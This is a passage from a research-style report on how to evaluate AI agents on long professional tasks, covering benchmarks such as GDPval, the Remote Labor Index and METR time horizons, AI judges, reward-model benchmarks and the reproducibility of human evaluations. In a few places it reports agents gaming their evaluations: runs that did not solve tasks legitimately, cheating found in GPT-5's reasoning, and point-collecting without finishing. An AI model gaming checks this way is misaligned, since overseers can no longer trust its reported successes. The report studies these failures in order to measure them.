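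If we ignore ties and assume that experts err independently and equally often on every pair, 71% agreement means that each expert picks the better deliverable 82% of the time. A majority of three would be right 92% of the time. Professionals who spend over an hour on a verdict are thus fairly reliable, but still wrong often enough that relying on a single grade per deliverable is risky.

The figure also includes agreement by chance. Experts who chose among win, tie and loss at random would score 56%. Chance agreement is higher for a weak model. GPT-4o's work won only 12.5% of the time, and two experts who each preferred it at random that often, with no ties, would agree 78% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement on the less capable models, and explain that these models' work is easier to tell from a professional's. Chance probably accounts for some of the higher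 agreement too. The researchers did not use kappa or Krippendorff's alpha because the three verdicts have an order, although alpha can allow for that.

In a second round of grading, other experts reviewed GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human version. In 23% of these ratings, they thought the model's work was better. In about 29%, they called it bad or catastrophic (catastrophic in roughly 3%). In the remaining half or so, they considered it acceptable but weaker than the human version. The win rate counts a slightly dull slide deck and a wrong diagnosis as one loss each, although the difference matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to use the model.

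The grading was also not perfectly blind, because the outputs contained clues to which model wrote them. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes named itself. Appearance also affected the grades. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work thoroughly, mostly for formatting faults, raised its win rate by five percentage points. Some of that gain reflects more usable work, since a client can't use a PDF full of black squares, but a model trained on these grades might learn to improve its layout before it learned to get the numbers right.

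### Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) from 240 freelance projects, including animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. They bought most of these as samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. The projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours, and half cost $200 or less.

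An evaluator studies the client's brief, the input files and the human deliverable, and then inspects the AI's version. She has a fixed amount of time for each project, writes a justification and chooses one of three verdicts:

1. The AI's work does not satisfy the brief as well as the human's, or is so much worse that a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the human's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
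3. It meets the second standard and is better overall than the human's.

The *automation rate* is the share of projects with a verdict of 2 or 3. Unlike a TrueSkill rating, it doesn't change when somebody adds another agent to the comparison. However, the scale has no clear place for work that is a little weaker than the human's but still acceptable to a client. Work of this kind was the most common description of GPT-5's losses in GDPval.

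The best agent in October 2025 had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. With so few successes, the 95% range is roughly 1% to 5%, so the rate can be used to distinguish two agents only if they differ greatly. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also asked evaluators to compare pairs of AI deliverables and say which came closer to completing the project. They converted these judgments into Elo ratings, fixing the human baseline at 1,000 so that scores stay comparable from year to year.

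The Remote Labor Index reports agreement above 94% between evaluators, far higher than in GDPval, but the two numbers are hard to compare. If the 94% refers to accepting or rejecting the work of agents that rarely succeed, it is close to what chance would produce, because two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. It may also be easy to agree that a corrupted file is unacceptable. A more demanding check would include work by human freelancers of varying skill, so that evaluators had to accept a fair share of the submissions. Evaluators also know which deliverable a human made, so any prejudice against AI work would lower the agents' scores without lowering agreement.

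GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both leave out work that is hard to judge. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects from the Remote Labor Index if their results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, or if they require talking to people. GDPval has no tasks that depend on communication or extensive unwritten knowledge, and experts rated 89% of its published requests as well specified. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's requests to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. The shortened requests are better suited to testing learning from human feedback, because the feedback could supply that context.

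### METR: tasks with checkable answers

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, avoids most of the grading by choosing tasks that a program can check. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert and then fit an S-shaped curve to each agent's successes and failures. In its simplest form, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

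where t is the expert's time, b sets how steeply success falls with length, and h is the agent's *50% time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon measures the length of the task for a person, not how long the agent works.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites METR's risk report of May 2026, in which the best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours. These two points imply that b is 2/3, so such a model would complete a three-hour task 72% of the time and a 96-hour task 20% of the time. Because success declines gradually as tasks get longer, length explains only part of what makes a task hard.

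METR updated its tests in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), based on MIT Technology Review reporting, time horizons in the original study doubled every four months. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

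The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR has few very long tasks and that the human times for them are more often guessed than measured. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. As models solve nearly all the tasks, the results also depend more on the analysis. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

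The human times are also a problem, because METR averages only the successful attempts. In a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could become anything from about 5 to 28 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

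Task length worked poorly as a measure of difficulty in BASALT. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes adds much less difficulty for a model than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. BASALT players took about 2 minutes to build the animal pen and 6.5 to build the house, so both tasks fall within the 2-to-30-minute range. METR's tasks are mostly software and BASALT's are not, but the result makes it less surprising that the longest Minecraft task was not always the hardest.

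In GDPval, models won most often on tasks of up to two hours, and less often as tasks got longer. This supports using length as a rough guide to difficulty over a range of hours. It does not isolate the effect of length, because a 50-hour task may also be a different kind of work from a 50-minute one.

### METR's tasks without checkable answers

Kinniment and colleagues also included tasks that a program cannot score, two of which Newsroom America describes. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

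Judging a design by whether it is useful to METR is like judging freelance work by whether the client would accept it. The judges would have to use the result, so they have good reason to notice flaws that a checklist would miss. But when every design fails, a pass/fail test doesn't separate those that could be fixed in an afternoon from those that are hopeless. Scoring designs on a graded scale or comparing them with each other would show improvement before any design passes.

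### Judging the product or the process

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index judge only the finished product, whereas BASALT's judges watched the agent at work. Judging the product saves a lot of time on long tasks:

| Task | Time to do it | Time for one comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASALT waterfall | 84 seconds | 296 seconds | 3.5 |
| BASALT house | 391 seconds | 375 seconds | 0.96 |
| GDPval, published tasks | 404 minutes | 109 minutes | 0.27 |

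An expert in GDPval compared two deliverables in about a quarter of the time it takes to produce one. Watching someone produce both would have taken over 13 hours. Each verdict is still expensive. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that the expert's time cost $86 at median wages, compared with $4.87 for a usable verdict in BASALT.

A judge who sees only the finished product can miss problems in how the model made it. The model can find the answer instead of working it out, or delete a client's other files along the way, and neither will show in the final spreadsheet. Automatic checks of the product have the same weakness. According to Metavert, METR's risk report found that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had been scored as successes, because the agent had not solved the task legitimately.

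Reading everything an agent did over many hours takes too much time to do for every run. Organisers could review the process for a random sample of runs and for every run that decides a prize. A model can also look for suspicious passages before people review a run. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. For tasks like BASALT's, where people also care whether the agent harms the village, judging the product alone is not enough unless it includes a record of everything the agent changed.

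### Milestones, rubrics and smaller parts

*Milestones* give an agent partial credit for completing stages of a task. Suppose an agent must get all ten steps of a project right to complete it. If it succeeds at each step 50% of the time, it completes 0.1% of projects. If a better training method raises its success rate at each step to 60%, it completes 0.6%. Over 240 projects, that is a difference of about one success, which is too small to notice. The average number of steps completed would rise from five to six, which is easy to measure.

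The same arithmetic is an argument against relying on milestones alone. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes only 35% of the projects, and a client has little use for a building plan with one wall missing. Someone also has to write milestones for each task, and an agent that takes a sensible route the writer didn't foresee will lose credit. If agents train on the milestones, they may also collect points without finishing, as the boat in CoastRunners did. It is safer to report the share of finished work that judges accept, alongside milestone scores that help diagnose failures.

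A *rubric* lists what a finished piece of work must contain, with marks for each item. With one, a less experienced judge can grade the work and a developer can see what went wrong. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for each project but gave them up because, particularly in design work, a deliverable could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. They also found that trained evaluators could reach an overall verdict fairly quickly, since they can go straight to a major fault without working through a long list. This suggests that rubrics may work poorly for tasks like the waterfall, where the quality people want is the hardest to write down. It is weaker evidence against using them for tasks such as checking a tax return, where most of the requirements are explicit.

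Unlike BASALT's judges, a judge of long work could reduce this risk by giving the overall verdict first and then using the rubric to explain it.

Splitting a task lets people judge parts that are short enough to check. OpenAI took this approach to summarising books in 2021. A book of 100,000 words takes nearly seven hours to read at 250 words a minute, so a judge who has to read it first can assess very few summaries in a week. She can read a 1,000-word section in four minutes and then judge a model's summary of it. The model can then combine the short summaries into longer ones, and she can check each longer summary against the shorter ones it came from.

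Judging the parts separately can miss errors that carry over from one stage to the next. If the summary of chapter two leaves out a letter that explains the ending, everyone who checks the later stages will work from a text without it, and each stage can look faithful to the one before. Graders can judge some qualities only by looking at the whole, such as whether a house suits its village or whether a report's recommendation follows from its analysis. Organisers who have parts judged separately should therefore also pay people who have read all of the source material to make some judgements of the whole.

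### Using these methods to test training

All of this evidence concerns finished systems. The models in GDPval differed in size, data, tools and training, so their scores do not show whether comparisons, corrections or written comments improved them most. To find out, researchers would have to train copies of one model, giving each copy a different feedback channel and the same number of expert hours.

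At 109 minutes per comparison of whole deliverables, BASALT's ten-hour limit would allow only five, which could provide at most 8 bits of information even with ties allowed. Written feedback is more attractive for long tasks than for short ones because the expert already spends most of her time reading the files, so a page of comments would add relatively little time. GDPval's graders wrote detailed justifications anyway. A benchmark could also collect feedback on short tasks or on parts of long ones and use whole long tasks only for the final test, which would show whether what the agent learned carries over.

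The final test is expensive too. The 385 comparisons needed to tell close rivals apart, which would take 40 hours for the BASALT house, would take 700 hours and cost about $33,000 for GDPval. Organisers therefore need to decide carefully how to spend the verdicts. If T is the number of tasks, A the number of attempts at each and J the number of judges per attempt, the uncertainty in an agent's average score is roughly

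variance = V(task) / T + V(attempt) / (T × A) + V(judge) / (T × A × J)

The three V terms represent how much results vary between tasks, between attempts at the same task, and between judges of the same attempt. Adding judges reduces only the last term, while adding tasks reduces all three. A fixed number of verdicts is therefore best spread over as many tasks as possible, with a second judge on just enough of them to measure agreement.

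In BASALT, a new task situation costs almost nothing because Minecraft generates the world. In GDPval, a new task needs a professional to write it, $361 worth of work to complete it and about five reviews, so the money may be better spent on another attempt at an existing task. Differences in difficulty between tasks also matter less when two training methods face the same tasks, since a hard task tends to lower both scores.

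Comparing both agents with the same human deliverable also lets researchers see whether a training method improves the work and whether the result is good enough to use. They would need to keep the test tasks out of training, as Mazeika and colleagues did by withholding 230 of their 240 projects. GDPval's range of occupations would allow a stricter separation, in which experts give the agent feedback on, say, accounting and nursing tasks, and other experts judge it on legal and engineering tasks.

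## Cheaper substitutes tested against human judges

When one expert comparison takes nearly two hours, developers cannot ask people to judge every new version of an agent. They need a faster test, such as a program that checks for success or a model used as the judge. Such a test is useful if it ranks agents in about the same order as human judges would.

An AI judge that usually agrees with people on single comparisons may still rank agents differently from them. Suppose people prefer agent A to agent B in 60% of comparisons, and an AI judge matches their verdicts only 75% of the time because it makes random errors. It will prefer A in 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 55% of comparisons, so A will still rank first given enough comparisons. Now suppose people consider A and B equally good, and a different AI judge matches their verdicts 90% of the time, but all its errors favour B because B's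 reports have a nicer layout. This judge will prefer B in 60% of comparisons and so rank it first.

### Replaying recorded scenarios

DeepMind tested several substitutes in the Playhouse, the simulated house where it also trained agents on annotators' marks. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (Abramson, Ahuja et al., 2022) used live sessions as the standard, in which a person gives an agent instructions for five minutes and judges how it does. Each agent went through about 2,200 sessions, or roughly 183 hours.

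This standard has a flaw of its own. People tended to give weaker agents somewhat easier instructions, which probably makes the gap between weak and strong agents look smaller than it is. The team's alternative, the Standardised Test Suite, puts every agent in the same situations:

1. Researchers pick scenarios from recordings of two people playing together, avoiding any recordings that the agents trained on.
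2. The software replays a scenario up to a takeover point, forcing the agent to repeat the recorded player's actions. The takeover point might come just after the instruction to take a ball from a shelf.
3. The agent then acts on its own for a fixed time.
4. Later, a person skims the video and marks the first moment of success or failure.
5. The agent's score is the share of these continuations that people marked as successes.

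The suite had 16 categories of ten scenarios, and each agent continued every scenario ten times, producing 1,600 videos. On average, the suite took less than a sixth as much human time as live evaluation. If live evaluation took 183 hours, the suite took at most 31, or just over a minute per video.

Abramson and colleagues compared the suite with two automatic measures, log probability and scripted tasks. Log probability, which is the training loss in another form, measures how well the agent predicts what human players did in recordings it has not trained on. In scripted tasks, a program gives the agent an instruction and checks the result. The table shows the correlation between each measure's ranking of agents and the ranking from live sessions, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The last column converts the correlation into the share of agent pairs that both methods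 would order the same way, assuming the scores roughly follow bell curves.

| Measure | Rank correlation with live evaluation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised Test Suite | 0.81 | 81% |
| Scripted tasks | 0.64 | 73% |
| Log probability | 0.46 | 66% |

Log probability is a poor substitute for human judges because it counts every action equally. An agent does nothing useful at most steps, so failing to predict the one moment when a person grasps the right object barely changes the average. The scripted tasks needed exact rules, such as how high an agent must lift an object, and covered only a small part of what people ask for.

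The reported significance levels imply that the comparison included about 19 agents. With so few, the 95% range is roughly 0.55 to 0.92 for the suite and 0.25 to 0.85 for the scripted tasks, so the suite's advantage is likely but not certain. Some of the agents were also deliberately weakened, such as one without vision, and a test can rank these correctly but still fail to separate two good agents.

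The people marking the videos made mistakes too. On reference videos with known answers, they reached close to 90% *balanced accuracy*, the average of their accuracy on true successes and on true failures. If they were 90% accurate on both, a true gap of 10 percentage points between two agents' success rates would appear as 8, but the order of the agents would not change.

These mistakes have a greater effect on comparisons with people. The average human player scored about 73% on the suite, while experts scored close to 100%. Abramson and colleagues reviewed 100 human attempts that had been marked as failures. In 59, the player had done something wrong or run out of time. The other 41 were due to the marking, with 11 plain mistakes, 15 overly strict judgements and 15 ambiguous cases. An agent that matches the average human score may therefore still play much worse than a competent human.

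The suite also omits parts of a live session. After the takeover point, the player who gives instructions stands still, so an agent cannot ask a question or hand over an object. The replayed opening comes from a human player, so the agent never has to recover from its earlier mistakes. In BASALT's waterfall task, a replay could stop just after a person had poured the water, which would test whether the agent can take a good picture but not whether it can find a good location. The software must also restore the world exactly, which is rarely possible outside a simulation.

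With the suite, the team could evaluate 5.5 times as many agents per month with 25% fewer annotators. The team tested more than 500 agents and raised the score by 24%. However, repeatedly selecting agents on the same 160 scenarios can favour those that happen to suit these scenarios, so a correlation measured on early agents may not hold for later ones. The team's best agent was too large to run fast enough for a live session, so nobody could check its suite score against the standard.

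### Milestones and block counts

A program that checks for success needs no human time once someone has written it. In *MineExplorer*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) used such programs to score AI agents on three-minute tasks in Minecraft. The programs check milestones, such as whether the agent holds a certain item or has entered a certain area. Some tasks have hidden stages, such as having to make a tool before mining the block the agent needs.

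Writing these checks still took human work. AI agents designed 1,039 tasks, along with their scenes and rules, and tested them in the game. Human reviewers then rejected 22% of the tasks as faulty, including 34% of those with four stages.

Ju and colleagues also asked people to watch attempts by one model, Claude Opus 4.6, and rate them from 1 to 5. Attempts that passed every milestone averaged close to 4, and those that passed none averaged below 3. This is reasonable evidence that the milestones can separate that model's good attempts from its bad ones. It does not show whether ranking models by milestones would match people's rankings, because people rated only one model.

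The ranking also depends on how the milestones are added up. GPT-5.4 came fourth of 18 models by the average share of milestones passed, but seventh by the share of tasks completed, behind three models that had passed fewer milestones. Human ratings of these four models could have shown which measure is closer to people's judgement. The rules, like the success criteria for Mirror, do not cover how good the result looks.

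The IGLU contests, held in 2021 and 2022, did compare several agents in both ways. Each agent received written instructions for building a structure out of coloured blocks in a Minecraft-like world. *IDAT* (Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) explains that a program compares the blocks the agent added or removed with the changes it should have made, and calculates an F1 score. This score, which is 1 for a perfect result, combines the share of the agent's changes that were correct with the share of the required changes that it made.

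For the human evaluation, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave instructions to two agents in turn, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one. They completed 45 of these assignments:

| Agent | F1 score | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Brain Agent | 0.254 | 17 of 30 (57%) |
| MHB-Pegasus | 0.178 | 13 of 32 (41%) |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.150 | 15 of 28 (54%) |

Mohanty and colleagues see some agreement between the F1 scores and the human judgments because Brain Agent came first in both. With three agents, this would happen by chance a third of the time. The other two agents swapped places, and people preferred the baseline to MHB-Pegasus in 9 of 15 direct comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for that win rate is 32% to 84%, so these comparisons neither confirm nor refute the F1 ranking of the two agents.

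The workers' comments were more useful than their choices. Workers complained that the agents did not follow instructions and placed blocks imprecisely. The F1 score does not distinguish between these faults. It also does not correct for position, so a perfect copy built one block too far to the left could score close to zero, although a person might easily accept it.

### AI judges of agents' work

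An AI judge can assess qualities that are hard to program. OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval agreed with the experts almost as often as they agreed with one another. Three studies from 2026 made similar comparisons for agents:

- Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, reconstructed real requests to coding agents and graded the resulting software on 11 qualities, from whether it runs to how easy it is to read.
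- Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaEval*, took 94 tasks from seven companies, including investment research and the screening of job applicants.
- Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026), in *EVA-Bench*, tested voice agents that handle phone calls, for instance to rebook a flight.

The table shows each study's agreement, corrected for chance with kappa. The values are only roughly comparable because the studies used different scales.

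| Study | AI judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Lu and colleagues | 0.70 and 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Bogavelli and colleagues | 0.78 to 0.85 | 0.74 to 0.83 |

In the test on coding agents, the judge did poorly on the full three-grade scale. For robustness, meaning how well the software handles errors, its kappa was exactly 0, as it would be if the judge gave every piece of software the same grade. The result looks much better when measured by agreement on whether a quality was at least partly acceptable. On that question, the judge matched the final human grades 93.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for individual annotators. Such figures can be high simply because most work is acceptable.

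Even the kappa of 0.14 may overstate how well the judge agrees with people. Shi and colleagues repeatedly revised the judge's instructions to bring its grades closer to those people had given a set of calibration examples, so agreement on new work could be lower. They used the judge to score 19 combinations of a model and its agent software but did not have people rank them, so the study does not show whether the judge's ranking is right.

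In *AlphaEval*, a strict expert, a lenient expert and Claude Opus 4.6 each made 1,000 judgements about whether a piece of work met a requirement. The model agreed with the strict expert 85.0% of the time and with the lenient one 89.7%, while the experts agreed with each other 84.7% of the time. Leniency doesn't change a ranking if it raises every agent's score equally. A judge that favours its own work is a bigger problem, and Lu and colleagues mention this known bias as a possible explanation for these results.

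The three highest-scoring agents all ran on Claude Opus 4.6, the model that served as judge, so some of their lead may come from the judge's bias toward its own model. Such bias cannot explain the whole lead, because these agents also led on procurement tasks, where a program checked the answers. Researchers could measure the bias by calculating, separately for each agent, how much higher the judge's scores are than the experts'.

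In *EVA-Bench*, the AI judge agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other on three of four measures. This does not make it a better judge than people. Suppose two people agree on 80% of cases. If the AI judge matches both people when they agree and one of them when they differ, its average agreement with them is 80% + ½ × 20% = 90%. Bogavelli and colleagues therefore point out that human agreement is not a strict upper limit for a judge.

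### Repeating the same verdict

An AI judge can give different verdicts on the same work. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) ran one judge three times and found that all three runs agreed in 76.3% of cases, while any two runs agreed 84.2% of the time on average. These figures imply that in nearly all the remaining cases, two runs agreed and the third differed. Taking the majority of three runs removes much of this randomness at little cost.

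This judge compared pairs of computer-written evaluations, including their plans and code, and chose the better one. It did not assess agents' work. It picked the same overall winner as the majority of three human experts in 39 of 40 cases. However, the experts preferred one system in 79.5% of comparisons, so a judge that always chose that system would also have agreed with them most of the time. On individual qualities, the judge matched the experts' majority in 75% of cases, but in only 50% when comparing the quality of the plans.

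Randomness in the judge may also matter less than randomness in the agent. Bogavelli and colleagues ran each voice agent five times on every scenario. In an analysis of some of the systems, differences between runs accounted for 40% to 80% of the variation in the AI judge's scores, while the judge's inconsistency accounted for 6% to 38%. This is another reason to add more runs per scenario before adding more verdicts per run.

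### Errors that people and AI judges share

A person and an AI judge who both favour sunny waterfall videos can both pick the worse video, as can two people with the same preference. If they both pick the better video in 80 of 100 pairs, both pick the worse one in 15 and disagree on the other 5, they agree 95% of the time. Neither a high kappa nor perfect consistency between runs would show the 15 shared errors.

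Language models used as judges are likely to share errors with human judges, because many of them learn from human preferences and can pick up people's weakness for confident writing or attractive layout. Adjusting a model's instructions until its judgments match people's, as Shi and colleagues did, can bring it closer to human mistakes as well as human standards.

An experiment in *Trace2Eval* shows how hard it can be to tell whether work has improved. After the first round of grading, other models turned the judge's criticisms into instructions, and each agent revised its software. Scores rose by 10 percentage points on average. In a test with five models, asking the agents to try again without the criticisms helped less, so the feedback had an effect. But the second round of grading used the same criteria and the same judge, so an agent could have raised its score either by fixing real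 faults or by making changes that this particular judge scores highly.

Some repairs were real. In one case, an agent had written an application's internal logic but left out the pages people needed to use it, and after the feedback it added working forms and menus. Researchers could estimate how much of the average improvement was real by asking people who had not seen the criticisms to compare the software before and after revision.

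Researchers can detect errors that human and AI judges share when they know the right answer from another source. For example, they could take a good financial report, change a figure so that its conclusion is wrong, and improve the layout. If both the people and the AI judge prefer the altered report, they share a weakness. An expert who spends several hours checking the figures can also provide a better standard than one who spends ten minutes.

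Combining different kinds of checks also helps. In *EVA-Bench*, a program compares the final state of a booking database with the correct one, while an AI judge checks whether the agent followed the company's policies and told the caller the truth. One system completed 74% of its tasks according to the program but averaged only 0.36 out of 1 from the AI judge. The database check would miss, for example, an agent that booked the right flight but told the caller the wrong fee.

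### Benchmarks for reward models

Researchers can also test a reward model before using it to train anything. They give it answers of known quality and count how often it scores the best one highest. This takes little computing and no new human judgments, but the goal is a system that behaves well after training on those scores.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They trained language models with several different reward models and had people compare the results on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between anonymous answers. They then examined which of 12 measures on fixed sets of answers best predicted people's choices. Accuracy on a large collection of human preferences was among the better predictors.

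*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the original RewardBench, and reward models scored about 20 points lower on it. Most of its questions have one good answer and three worse ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The scores predicted well how reward models performed in *best-of-N sampling*, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. They predicted the results of reinforcement learning less reliably. A reward model with a high score could still produce poor results, particularly if it came from a different model family than the language model being trained.

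One reason is that training and sampling seek out the answers with the highest scores, while a benchmark mostly contains ordinary ones. Suppose 1% of a language model's answers have a fault that the reward model mistakes for excellence. In a test with random pairs, only about 2% of pairs would include such an answer, so the fault could lower accuracy by at most about 2 points. But if the reward model chooses the best of 64 answers, the chance that at least one has the fault is

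1 − 0.99⁶⁴ = 47%

Nearly half of the chosen answers would then be faulty. Reinforcement learning could make the problem worse by teaching the language model to produce the fault more often.

Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. A reward model that gives three answers 0, 1 and 2 points has the same accuracy as one that gives them 0, 0.01 and 0.02. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Razin, Wang and colleagues proved that training can be extremely slow when the reward model's scores hardly vary across the language model's answers, even if it ranks every answer correctly. A less accurate reward model with more varied scores can train the language model faster. They also showed that the same reward model can work well for one language model and badly for another, so one accuracy figure can't predict the result for both.

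*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak positive relation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the model trained with it, in controlled experiments with simulated preferences. This fits the experience of the BASALT team whose reward model was over 80% accurate but did not visibly improve its agent. Low accuracy is a good reason to reject a reward model, but even an accurate one has to be tried in training to see whether it helps.

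Newer benchmarks apply the idea to agents. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 recorded attempts by web agents, which experts checked for success, harmful side effects and needless repetition. None of the 12 AI judges tested was best on every type of task. The original tasks' programmed checks tended to miss successes, so they were not a safe standard for evaluating the AI judges. The benchmark measures how well the judges agree with experts on existing attempts. It does not test whether training on the judges' verdicts would improve an agent.

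### Daily development and final rankings

A wrong result during development may waste a few days of a team's work, but a later test can correct it. A final ranking needs stronger evidence because it may determine who wins a prize or which method other researchers adopt.

The Standardised Test Suite is good enough for daily development, at least in simulated worlds. But it probably orders about one pair of agents in five differently from live evaluation, too many for a final ranking of close rivals. Log probability is useful for spotting a training run that has clearly failed. Milestones and block counts help developers find where an agent goes wrong, but they should decide a ranking only when the program checks everything people want from the task. Reward-model benchmarks can reduce a long list of candidates to a few worth a full training run.

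AI judges are suitable for comparing versions of an agent during development, provided the team has checked them on similar work and the agent has not trained on their verdicts. For a final ranking, organisers can combine AI verdicts with a smaller number of human ones. Suppose an AI judge passes 70% of an agent's 1,000 attempts. People then check 100 of these at random and pass 64, while the AI judge passed 72 of the same 100. The AI judge therefore overestimates the success rate by about 8 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 62%.

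If the AI judge and the people disagreed on 10 of the 100 attempts, the corrected rate would have a standard error of about 3.4 points. The 100 human verdicts alone would give a standard error of 4.8 points, and it would take about 200 of them to reach 3.4. The AI judge therefore halves the number of human verdicts needed in this example, but it would save less if it disagreed with people more often.

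Organisers need to make this correction separately for each agent, because a judge may overrate one and underrate another. The people checking the sample should not see the AI judge's verdicts, which could influence their own. The sample also has to be random. If people review only the attempts that were difficult for the AI judge to assess, they will miss its confident errors.

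## Repetitions and audits of human evaluations

Developers test each of these substitutes against human verdicts. This makes sense only if a second group of people would have given similar verdicts, which researchers seldom check. A few projects have repeated published human evaluations, reviewed how researchers report them, or audited public websites that rank AI systems by vote. Most of the evidence concerns written text rather than agents, but judges do a similar job in both cases, rating or comparing the outputs of several systems.

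### Evaluations that nobody can repeat

ReproHum, a British-funded project with partner laboratories in several countries, set out to repeat human evaluations of language-processing systems and learn which designs give stable results. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes the search for suitable experiments, which started with 177 papers from 2018 to 2022. Most of the papers dropped contained no new human evaluation, and a few would have cost too much to repeat or needed specialists such as doctors. Of the 116 papers left, fewer than 5% gave enough public information for anyone to repeat the experiment.

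The team then wrote to the authors about all 116 papers. They got replies for 39% of the papers and enough material to continue for 20 papers. The most common reason authors could not help was that a graduate student had left and nobody had kept the files. Even after long exchanges, the team could not always find out how many people had judged the outputs, or which outputs they had seen. Complete information was available for experiments in only 15 papers.

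Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, checked the 5% estimate on 20 randomly chosen papers containing 26 experiments, using only public information. The number of judges was clear in 14 experiments, and the instructions to judges were clear in three. Only one paper supplied both the outputs and the form the judges filled in. BASALT is unusually well documented, since its organisers released the videos, the form and the verdicts.

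Five of the first six experiments that the project selected also had flaws that made a repeat questionable. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz) later reported flaws in every experiment chosen for the coordinated study. In some, the software loaded the wrong system's outputs. In others, researchers excluded judges or answers without a rule set beforehand, or published wrong figures. An exact repeat would have copied these mistakes, so the project decided to correct and standardise each experiment and have two laboratories run it.

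### How close the repeats came

*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports the project's latest results. Its main measure is CV\*, a coefficient of variation corrected for small samples. For two results, CV\* is almost exactly their difference as a percentage of their average, once the scale has been shifted to start at zero. For example, one system's questions for children scored 4.71 for readability in the original study and 3.85 in the repeat, on a scale from 1 to 5. The shifted scores are 3.71 and 2.85, so CV\* is 26. Belz and colleagues call values up to about 10 good, up to about 30 medium and anything higher poor.

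The 2025 round contained eight repeats of six experiments. The last column shows how many pairs of systems ranked in the same order as in the original experiment.

| What judges did | Judges | CV\* against the original | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the most and least informative of four summaries | 7 | 1 | 6 of 6 |
| Picked the text closer in meaning to the original | 120 in each repeat | 5 and 5 | 6 of 6, both times |
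| Rated readability from 1 to 5 | 5 | 26 | 3 of 3 |
| Rated how well a sentence kept its meaning, from 0 to 100 | 6 | 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Picked the better of two summaries | 4 | 43 and 23 | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 |
| Said whether a scientific definition contained an error | 2 | 59 | 1 of 3 |

Five of the eight repeats ranked all the systems in the same order as the original. This is better than the project's earlier survey of repeats, in which the order matched in only 3 of 13 comparisons, although a single pair would match half the time by chance. In the readability experiment, the new judges scored every system 0.6 to 0.9 points lower but ranked them identically. Such a shift would not affect a benchmark that only ranks agents, but it would distort one that reports how many attempts are good enough. Agreement was much worse for the 0-to-100 rating of meaning, where the system that came first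 in the original came last in the repeat.

A weakness of CV\* is that it depends on which end of the scale counts as zero. In the comparison of two summaries, the better one received a 1 and the other a 2, and one system's average ranks in the three runs give a CV\* of 35. If the better summary had received the 2, the same judgments would have given a CV\* of 22. The order of the systems does not depend on this choice, so it is a safer guide than CV\* for a ranking of more than two systems.

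Across the 26 experiments repeated between 2023 and 2025, CV\* was good in 8, medium in 13 and poor in 5. Some designs did better than others:

- With one exception, every experiment with at least seven judges had a CV\* below 23.
- Of the experiments with a CV\* below 11, seven offered judges at most three possible answers.
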